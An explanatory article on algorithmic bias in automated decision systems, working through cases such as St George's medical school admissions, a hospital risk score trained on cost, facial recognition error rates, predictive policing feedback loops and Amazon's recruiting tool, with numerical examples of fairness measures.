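# Algorithmic bias in automated decisions and the programmer's duty to test for it and reduce it

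## What is an automated decision, and when is it biased?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or ranking that influences one. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, lenders to judge borrowers, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Algorithmic bias usually means that such a system treats some groups of people worse than others, often without anyone intending it, but people can mean quite different things by the term. A British case from the 1980s illustrates several of these meanings.

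### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. About three quarters of applicants were rejected at that stage, on paper alone, and roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Franglen wanted to save his colleagues time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between human assessors. He studied how the selectors chose, wrote rules to match, and kept adjusting them. By 1979 the program's gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

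The program used the national application form to give each applicant a single score, which determined who got an interview. Factors in the score included academic performance, sex and race. Applicants did not state their race on the form, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect of this in November 1986. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes walking past an office where an administrator was entering applications. He asked the administrator to make the applicant on the screen male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. He then asked for the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection. Collier had improvised what researchers now call a paired test, which gives a system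 two cases that differ only in a sign of group membership. The 18-point gap fits the penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman (though the magazine describes these points as subtracted, and on Collier's screen they were added).

Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's law against race discrimination. In its February 1988 report, the commission found that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination in admissions, and that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year might have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, gives the 60 for a single year and for non-Caucasian applicants only, so the figure is at best a rough upper limit. Hansard's *St George's Medical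 School* (1988) records that the school accepted the finding. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had earlier turned down.

The commission also criticised the staff. Many did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report it. According to Collier, though, one of them, the administrator, had raised the problem internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong.

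Anyone who checked only the make-up of the student body would have missed the problem, because the school looked better than its neighbours. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian students had got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places after exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. Those non-Caucasian students who came through clearing had earned the grades after the program had marked them down.

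### How such a system is made

The program at St George's made automated decisions, even though human interviewers decided on everyone it let through, because its score was final for the people it screened out. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) likewise counts any system that automates decisions about people "either wholly or in part", and most systems in use automate them only in part.

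Franglen built his program by hand, including those penalties. Later writers often describe it as if it had learned from data. For instance, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls the school's old admission files its training data. But the commission's words, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) quote in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, suggest that a person watched the selectors' decisions over several years, "adjusting the program accordingly".

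Many systems still run on hand-written rules, such as software that checks whether a claimant is eligible for a benefit. Anyone with access can read these rules, but they don't allow for situations the rule-writer did not foresee. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a system for allocating home care in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

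A trained model comes about differently. Take a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan. The programmer starts from past cases, in a table with one row for each earlier borrower. Most of the columns hold inputs: facts the bank will also know about a new applicant, such as income, debts and years in the same job. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the system is to predict, here whether the borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm then looks for the way of combining the inputs that comes closest to the labels over the whole table. In the simplest models this means finding a weight for each input:

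score = (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × debts) + (w₃ × years in job) + …

The algorithm adjusts the weights until the gap between scores and labels stops shrinking, and another formula turns the score into a probability. The finished model can then score people who were never in the table. For example, it might estimate that a new applicant has a 5% chance of defaulting.

To turn this prediction into a decision, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and the data alone don't determine it. Suppose the bank earns £100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £900 on one that goes bad. If the chance of default is *p*, the bank's expected gain is 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, which is above zero as long as *p* is below 10%. So it lends to the applicant at 5%, and makes £50 on average from each such loan. A bank with higher profit margins could use the same model, set a higher cut-off and accept people whom the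 first bank refuses. A medical school that can interview only a quarter of its applicants sets the cut-off so that a quarter of them pass.

The label is also a choice. It can be a later event, like a default, or an earlier human judgment, such as whether the selectors invited this person. A model trained on judgments will copy the judges' good and bad habits. One trained on events may do better than the judges, but only if the event is a decent measure of what the organisation wants, which is often doubtful. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) describes a university that wants to predict "student success". The university could measure success by grades, salary after graduation or the prestige of the graduate's employer, and each choice may favour different students.

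Programmers can now also use a general language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to respond to whatever text it receives. The programmer gives it a CV, a job description and a plain English instruction to rate the candidate from 1 to 10, and it returns a number. The employer needs no table of past cases and chooses no label. This is quick and cheap, but nobody at the company has set any weights or can point to the examples they came from. The model's criteria come partly from the instruction and partly from its training, and details not mentioned in the instruction may affect the rating.

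### What "bias" can mean

*Algorithmic bias in autonomous systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, which does not in itself imply blame. What people mean by "biased" therefore depends on the standard they have in mind. To a statistician, a system is biased when its errors lean in one direction, as when a model puts everybody's risk of default five percentage points too high. Journalists and regulators more often mean that results differ between groups, for example because the system selects fewer women than men or makes more mistakes about one group than another. In everyday speech, "biased" is an accusation that the result is unjust.

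Any of these can occur without the others. The model that overstates everyone's risk by five points is in error, but if two groups have the same spread of true risks, it will refuse the same share of each. A breast cancer screening programme that invites far more women than men produces a large gap between groups, yet few people object. Danks and London give two harder cases from American employment figures, in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population. Whether either reflects an injustice depends on what produced it and on what one thinks the right distribution would be, which employment figures alone cannot settle.

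A decision can also be unjust when there is no gap between groups. Some American courts use risk scores to help decide which defendants to hold in jail before trial, and critics have mostly attacked the racial differences in those scores. *algorithmic fairness category error* supposes that investigators had found no such difference. It might still be equally wrong to jail anyone, whatever their race, for crimes they have not yet committed.

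The St George's case shows that an accurate program can still be unfair. Franglen judged his program by how often it agreed with the selectors, and by that standard it had very little error. It was unjust because it reproduced their decisions so closely. Removing the penalties for race and sex would presumably have made it agree with them less. Danks and London describe the opposite choice, in which a programmer building a system to allocate healthcare might deliberately train it on data that show the world as it ought to be, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

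Some researchers deal with the ambiguity by using separate words. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" for facts about a system and "fairness" for the moral or legal judgment of those facts. This is a good habit because anyone who alleges bias must then give a measurement before arguing that the system is unfair. Most people don't make this distinction, so a reader who sees "bias" in a headline still has to work out which sense the writer intends.

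Fazelpour and Danks argue that a mathematical model can be biased, because programmers nearly always tune it to do well on some measure of success, and picking the measure means deciding what matters. This answers an older objection that mathematics, like a hammer, cannot be biased. They add that bias depends on where people use a system as well as on its code, so the same student-support model could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) also defends the view that algorithms themselves can be biased, but separates the question of where a bias is located from the question of who is responsible for it. That distinction seems right for St George's, where the penalties were in the program but it would be odd to hold the program responsible for them.

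### Different treatment and different impact

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. Programmers have largely borrowed this distinction. European lawyers call much the same ideas direct and indirect discrimination.

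The Race Relations Act, which applied to St George's, covered both direct and indirect discrimination. *Proof and Evidence of Discrimination* (Bindman, 1990) sets out the tests for each. Direct discrimination meant treating someone less favourably on racial grounds, and the victim did not have to prove intent. Indirect discrimination meant applying the same condition to everyone when a considerably smaller proportion of one racial group could meet it and it left the claimant worse off. Whoever imposed the condition could still escape liability by justifying it on grounds unrelated to race.

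St George's engaged in disparate treatment, since its program added points for being non-Caucasian. Franglen's apparent wish to be consistent was no defence. If he had instead left out race and sex and given credit to applicants with a doctor in the family, the rule would have been the same for everyone. If far fewer applicants from immigrant families could have benefited from it, the complaint would have been disparate impact, and the dispute would have been about whether the school had a good enough reason for the rule.

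### A worked example

Disparate impact is measured with numbers, and the ones in this example are invented. A company uses an automated screen to decide which applicants to interview. It receives 1,000 applications from group A, of whom 500 are qualified for the job, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 300 are.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 60 |
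| Unqualified, selected | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Nearly every measure of group bias in a yes-or-no decision divides one of these numbers by a total. The measures differ in whether that total counts everyone who applied, everyone the screen selected, or everyone who was truly qualified.

| Rate | Meaning here | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
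| Base rate | Share of applicants who are qualified | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | Share of applicants the screen selects | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Precision | Share of selected people who are qualified | 400 / 500 = 80% | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| False negative rate | Share of qualified people the screen rejects | 100 / 500 = 20% | 60 / 300 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified people the screen selects | 100 / 500 = 20% | 60 / 700 = 8.6% |

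The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for group B it is 30 / 50, or 0.6.

A "positive" here is a favorable result for the applicant, so a false positive benefits them. In a system that flags defendants as dangerous, a positive counts against the defendant, and a false positive may mean jail for someone who would have done no harm. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it helps to check whether a positive favors or harms the person before interpreting a system's error rates.

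An applicant from group B could call the screen unfair because her group gets interviews at three fifths the rate of group A. The programmer could reply that a qualified person has the same 80% chance of selection in either group, and that people invited to interview are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from. An unqualified applicant from group B could then object that unqualified people in group A are selected more than twice as often. All three are correct about the rates, but they disagree about which rate should be equal, as do philosophers and computer scientists.

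All of them also rely on the word "qualified", which in a real company would be a label that somebody recorded. Suppose that 100 of the people in group B whom the screen rejected were labeled unqualified but could have done the job. The selection rate and the precision stay the same, but the screen has now missed 160 of 400 qualified people in group B, a false negative rate of 40%, twice that of group A.

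## How does bias enter a system that nobody meant to be unfair?

A wrong label, like the one that hid 100 qualified applicants in the last example, is one of several ways a system can become unfair without anyone intending it. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, sorts them by the source of the bias. Preexisting bias is present in society or an organisation before anyone writes the software, like the prejudice of the selectors whom Franglen copied at St George's. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or the design. In the 1980s, for instance, travel agents booked flights from screens that showed only a few at a time, and airlines whose flights came up on a later screen lost business. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, often because the world has changed. The program that matches American medical graduates to hospital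 posts dates from the early 1950s, when few women trained as doctors. As more did, more couples wanted posts in the same city, and the program had no good way to handle these requests.

These categories overlap when a system learns from data, because a prejudice in society can enter the system through the label, the choice of examples or the inputs. It is easier to see what went wrong by following a project in order, from the choice of label to the point when the system's own decisions become data. *Landscape Summary*, a 2019 review by Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene for a British government advisory body, found relatively few studies that measured bias in systems in use, partly because outsiders can rarely get access to the systems and their data.

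### The label measures the wrong thing

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software picks out the patients who seem likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had its scores for patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

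The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. If the score measured the need for care, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally sick. At the 97th percentile, though, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

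The software did not use race. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did this well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A programmer who compared predicted with actual costs in each group would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how sick they were.

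Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and childcare, and that some Black patients trust doctors less or get different treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Their own data show the gap but not how much each of these causes contributes to it.

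To see what a better label would do, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

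The study is better known for a larger change, from a simulation in which the Black share of patients whom the software would enrol automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier white patients above the enrolment cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which is information no model could have in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

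Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but their choices barely made up for the bad label. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Cost was a defensible label because part of the programme's purpose was to save money, bills are easy to obtain, and public agencies and academics used the same label. As a proxy for illness, it worked well on average, but its errors differed between groups.

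### The data leave people out

Once programmers have a label, they collect examples. A learning algorithm usually reduces the total error over all of them, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result. If the test data have the same shortage, the overall error rate can hide the problem. Suppose a system makes mistakes on 35% of photos of darker-skinned women and 1% of all others, and darker-skinned women are 5% of the test photos. Its overall error rate is (0.05 × 35%) + (0.95 × 1%), or 2.7%, which looks low.

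In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned faces made up about 80% or more of each of the two standard test collections they examined, so they built their own from photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

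*Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, a Brookings think-tank report, gives the products' overall error rate as "less than one percent", but that was the rate for lighter-skinned men. It attributes the gap largely to too few darker-skinned faces in the training data. That explanation is plausible, but Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested the products, could not see the training data.

Guessing a person's sex is also a different task from face recognition in the strict sense, which looks for other photos of the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. Many did badly on East Asian faces, but several from China did well. Chinese developers presumably had plenty of East Asian faces to train on, so this is good but indirect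 evidence that the mix of training data matters.

Some algorithms are now much better, but an old one can stay in use for years. British police make about 25,000 searches a month, comparing photos of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody pictures, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test that it published that December. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody pictures, balanced by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. When the volunteer was in the database, the algorithm ranked the right picture first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

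The differences between groups were in searches for people who were not in the database, where any match is false. At one setting, the algorithm returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The often-quoted ratio of almost 100 to 1 between the rates for Black and white women is very uncertain, because the rate for white women is based on about one false match. The gap is still much too large to be due to chance.

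The laboratory does not say what caused the bias, but outdated software may be part of the cause. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police had version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current, and Cognitec, the maker, says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), this algorithm made no mistakes for any group on the same volunteers' photos, over a wide range of settings. But the photos were mostly sharp and well posed, and police often have only a frame from a security camera. Outside that range of settings, some gaps between groups appeared. At a very strict setting, for example, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black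 men and 90.2% of Black women who were in the database. In its *Summary* (2025) of this second test, the Home Office promises to monitor how fairly the new service works in use.

The Home Office planned to start operational tests of the new algorithm in early 2026. That November, the police inspectorate still found that the algorithm wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* story.

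### The label repeats old judgments

Even a complete sample is no help if the label records what prejudiced people decided, because the model will copy their prejudices.

The usual example is a recruiting tool at Amazon. Brookings reports that engineers built it from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and compared applicants with the company's mostly male engineering department. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" or came from graduates of women's colleges. Amazon abandoned it and told Reuters that its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

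A shortage of women in the data, which is often given as the explanation for this case, would not by itself produce such a penalty. If 10% of the men's CVs and 10% of the women's had led to a job, the word "women's" would not have helped the model predict an applicant's chances, however few women there were. With few examples, the model might give the word a weight by accident, but that weight could as easily be positive as negative. A consistent penalty suggests that the outcome the engineers chose as a sign of success was less common among women, or that the engineers were in effect rewarding resemblance to the men already there.

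St George's is still the better-measured case, because Amazon published no error rates. At St George's, Franglen adjusted his rules by hand until they closely matched the selectors' decisions.

### One model serves groups that differ

Even when the label is sound and every group is in the data, the model can still go wrong if the same fact means different things for different people. Suppose 90% of a bank's past borrowers are from group A and 10% are from group B. Among borrowers with steady work, 5% default in either group. In group A, a year out of work raises the chance of default to 15%. In group B, those who took a year off mostly did so to look after children, and their chance of default stays at 5%.

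If gaps in work are equally common in the two groups and the model does not know who belongs to which, its best estimate for anyone with a gap is the average:

(0.9 × 15%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 14%

This is nearly right for group A and almost three times too high for group B. A bank that lends only when the chance of default is below 10% would turn away everyone in group B with a gap, although they are as safe as the people it accepts. The average error across all borrowers would hardly show it. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can be highly accurate on average and still systematically discriminate against some groups.

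Removing a protected trait such as sex from a system may make it less fair. For example, some American courts use COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that women in Broward County, Florida, with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who treated all sevens alike would overestimate the danger from women. A model that took account of sex could correct this.

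In the hospital data, the same input can also mean different things for different patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients' bills included more emergency visits and dialysis, and less surgery and specialist care, than those of white patients with similar health. One patient might have a low specialist bill because they were well, and another because they never got a referral.

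### The cut-off leaves out some of the costs

Whoever sets the cut-off naturally thinks first of their own costs. The bank, for instance, set its 10% limit by weighing its own profits against its losses. If it refuses a borrower who would have repaid, she may lose a house or go to a more expensive lender, but the calculation doesn't include that loss. The training objective often has the same gap, because it counts every error equally no matter whom it hurts.

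The British police database is a well-documented example. The algorithm gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns a match only if the score exceeds a threshold. The next table shows the results of the National Physical Laboratory's test as the threshold fell. The second column covers searches for people in the database, and the others show how often a search for someone not in it produced a false match.

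| Threshold | Right person found | False match, Black women | False match, Black men | False match, white women | False match, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds the right person in another 1.6% of searches. It also multiplies false matches for Black women by eight, while white men have none at either threshold. When a match is false, somebody other than the person in the suspect's photo may become a suspect because their old custody picture looks similar. In these tests, that person usually belonged to the same group as the person in the photo.

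Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to the council's documents. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order a month later.

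It's hard to tell how many good leads the police lost, because the council's documents give the number of possible matches but not the number of correct ones. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have removed only about 7% of the correct matches, so many of the lost leads may have been false. But blurred photos get lower scores even when the match is right, so a threshold that works in a laboratory could discard many good leads in real cases.

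The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office states that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. Based on the laboratory's table, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

Officials say that a trained operator and an investigator check each match, and that the police never act on the algorithm alone. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found a year later that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that a few officers had relied on matches too heavily, which makes this safeguard look weaker.

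A stricter threshold would still have left some inequality. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the algorithm found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. A miss may benefit a guilty suspect but harm a victim, or the family of a missing person whom the police are trying to identify.

The algorithm is also only one source of unequal results, because it matters whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would come up as the best false match at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of photos from each group, 37% of these people would be Black women. With photos in proportion to arrests, the figure falls to 9%, because police arrest few Black women. Even so, Black women made up only about 1% of the arrests in that calculation, so they would still be heavily overrepresented. (The test database held equal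 numbers of each group, which the real one surely does not, so the true share could be lower.)

### The system's decisions become its next data

Many systems keep learning from the results of their own decisions. If a bank refuses everybody from a certain postcode, it will never find out that some of them would have repaid. In an example from Brookings, a company that mostly shows Black users advertisements for expensive credit cards gets clicks on those cards and no evidence about how these users would respond to cheaper ones.

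A well-known case is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but officers have patrolled district A more, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in district B. Each of the ten patrols finds five offences a week wherever it goes.

1. The software sends patrols in proportion to recorded crime, so six go to A and four to B.
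2. The six patrols find 30 offences, and the four find 20.
3. The records now show 90 offences in A and 60 in B, which is still 60% and 40%.
4. The software sends six patrols to A again.

The new data appear to confirm the old, and nobody will ever be able to tell from the records that the districts are the same. If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, all ten go to A in the first week and find 50 offences. The totals become 110 and 40, so A's share of recorded crime rises to 73%. It reaches 80% a week later and 93% after ten weeks, though crime has not changed in either district.

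In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, with similar rates for Black and white residents. But the algorithm would have sent officers mostly to a few poorer, largely non-white areas, and would have subjected Black people to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people. When they assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20%, the algorithm's predictions for those areas kept rising.

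*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, models patrol decisions as draws from an urn of coloured balls. The colour of the ball decides which of two districts gets the patrol, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, nearly all the balls eventually have its colour. A district with 11 crimes for every 10 next door would end up with almost all the patrols, although its proportionate share would be 52%.

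Their remedy was to give less weight to crimes in places where officers were already likely to be. In the example, this would mean multiplying the 30 offences in A by 0.4 and the 20 in B by 0.6. Each district would then add 12 to the records, and each district's share of them would gradually move towards half.

These results depend on police finding the crimes themselves. Burglary victims usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so earlier patrols affect burglary reports less. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. PredPol's makers have said that their product does not use drug crimes, so the Oakland results show what could happen with the wrong data, not what the product did. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, P. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between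 days when officers followed the algorithm's maps and days when they followed a human analyst's. This suggests that the loop is not inevitable, but two of the researchers had helped found PredPol, and the trial compared the algorithm with existing police practice, which may have had the same bias.

### Does biased data always produce a biased model?

If prejudiced people decided who got into the training data, a model may treat the group they mistreated more favourably than if they had been fair. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that this reversal can happen, contrary to the common summary "bias in, bias out".

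The main example is police searches. An officer sees things that never reach the records, such as how nervous somebody looks. Suppose half of the pedestrians who look identical in the records are nervous and the other half are calm. In each race, 20% of the nervous ones and 4% of the calm ones carry something illegal, so the true average for each race is 12%.

Suppose police officers search a white pedestrian only if the chance of finding something is above 10%. They search the nervous ones and find something 20% of the time. Because they are prejudiced against Black pedestrians, they search all of them and find something 12% of the time. A programmer then trains a model, with race among its inputs, to predict whether a search will succeed, using the people whom officers searched because only their outcomes are known. The model predicts a risk of 20% for white pedestrians and 12% for Black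 ones, although the two groups are equally likely to be carrying something. If the police now search only people with a predicted risk above 15%, they will search white pedestrians and no Black ones.

The result changes if the programmer picks a different label, even with the same officers and the same pedestrians:

| What the model predicts | Whom it learns from | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
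|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds something | People the officers searched | 20% | 12% |
| An officer searches the person | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| An officer searches the person and finds something | Everyone | 10% | 12% |

The second model copies the officers' decisions and therefore their prejudice. The third copies their prejudice less obviously, by counting everyone they did not search as carrying nothing. This makes white pedestrians look safer because officers did not search half of them. Predictive policing makes much the same mistake when it treats unrecorded crimes as crimes that did not happen.

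In hiring, prejudice reduces the number of examples from a group instead of increasing it, but the argument still holds. A manager who dislikes a group hires only its strongest candidates. They do unusually well at the job, so a model trained on staff performance will expect too much of later applicants from that group. Its predictions become less accurate, but the error favours the applicants.

Rambachan and Roth prove this result under fairly strict conditions. The outcome must be known only for people the decision-maker chose, and the programmer must train on their data alone, without correcting for how they were selected. The decision-maker must also know something relevant that is missing from the data. The prejudice must consist of applying a different threshold to one group. If officers judge one group less accurately, or believe a false stereotype, the result may differ. The recorded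 outcome must also be true. An officer who plants evidence on Black pedestrians, or a manager who gives women lower ratings for the same work, corrupts the label, and the usual saying applies again.

The model's inputs also need to include each person's group or other data from which it can be inferred. If the group can be only partly inferred, the effect can be in either direction.

To check the theory on more realistic data, Rambachan and Roth used records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They hid the officer's stated reason for each stop from the models, to stand in for the missing information, and discarded some of the searches to simulate officers with varying degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model that predicted whether a search would succeed put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while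 the two models that used the other labels put more there. The prejudice was artificial and took exactly the form that the theory requires, so the simulation doesn't show how often real data meet the theory's conditions.

The argument also applies to employers who try to help a disadvantaged group by setting a lower hiring bar for it. The people they hire from that group may perform less well on average than those who had to clear the higher bar. A model trained on these employees' performance could then be harsher on the group than if the employer had never tried to help.

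## Why does leaving out race or sex not make a system fair?

The hospital software did not use race, yet it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Researchers call the practice of leaving out race, sex and similar traits "fairness through unawareness," or "blindness." It often fails because of how training works, though many people expect it to make a system fair.

A system is trained only to match the labels unless a programmer adds another goal. Any input that improves the match gets a weight, whatever it means to people. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes an applicant's race or name as a candidate predictor like any other, "variable X42". If the labels differ between groups, a column correlated with group membership helps to predict them. Deleting the race column does not change the goal of training,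 so other columns correlated with race become more useful. The system will be fair only by luck unless somebody works to make it fair.

### A club that gives the group away

Suppose a company's managers hired 50% of 1,000 past applicants from group A and 30% of 1,000 from group B, although the two groups were equally qualified. The application form asked about memberships, and 60% of group B belonged to a certain club, compared with 5% of group A. The managers ignored the club, so within each group they hired members and non-members at the same rate.

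| | Group A | Group B | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 600 | 25 + 180 = 205 | 205 / 650 = 31.54% |
| Non-members | 950 | 400 | 475 + 120 = 595 | 595 / 1,350 = 44.07% |

A programmer now deletes the group column and trains a model on club membership alone, with "was hired" as the label. The best available prediction is 31.54% for members and 44.07% for everyone else. The average scores are then:

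Group A: (0.05 × 31.54%) + (0.95 × 44.07%) = 43.4%

Group B: (0.60 × 31.54%) + (0.40 × 44.07%) = 36.6%

Deleting the column reduced the gap from 20 points to about 7. It also hid the cause, because anyone who inspects the model will find a penalty for club membership but no mention of group. The 50 club members in group A now receive this penalty too, though the managers were not biased against them.

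The gap in decisions can be much larger than the gap in scores. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 40%, it will select all the non-members and none of the members. That means 95% of group A and 40% of group B get interviews, an impact ratio of 0.42. The blind model's decisions are therefore more unequal than those of the prejudiced managers it learned from, whose ratio was 0.6.

### Amazon and Facebook

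Amazon's recruiting tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", shows how hard it is to remove every clue to a person's sex. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on interviews with five people who knew the project. Amazon began the work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each of which learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men.

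The engineers edited the models to be neutral towards the terms they had found. But the models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Few programmers would think to forbid either word as an input, and Dastin's sources said that the models might still discriminate in other ways after the edits.

The sources said that Amazon's tool, besides being biased against women, recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. This more basic failure may also have led Amazon to give up the tool, though people often assume the bias was the reason. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It did not dispute that its recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

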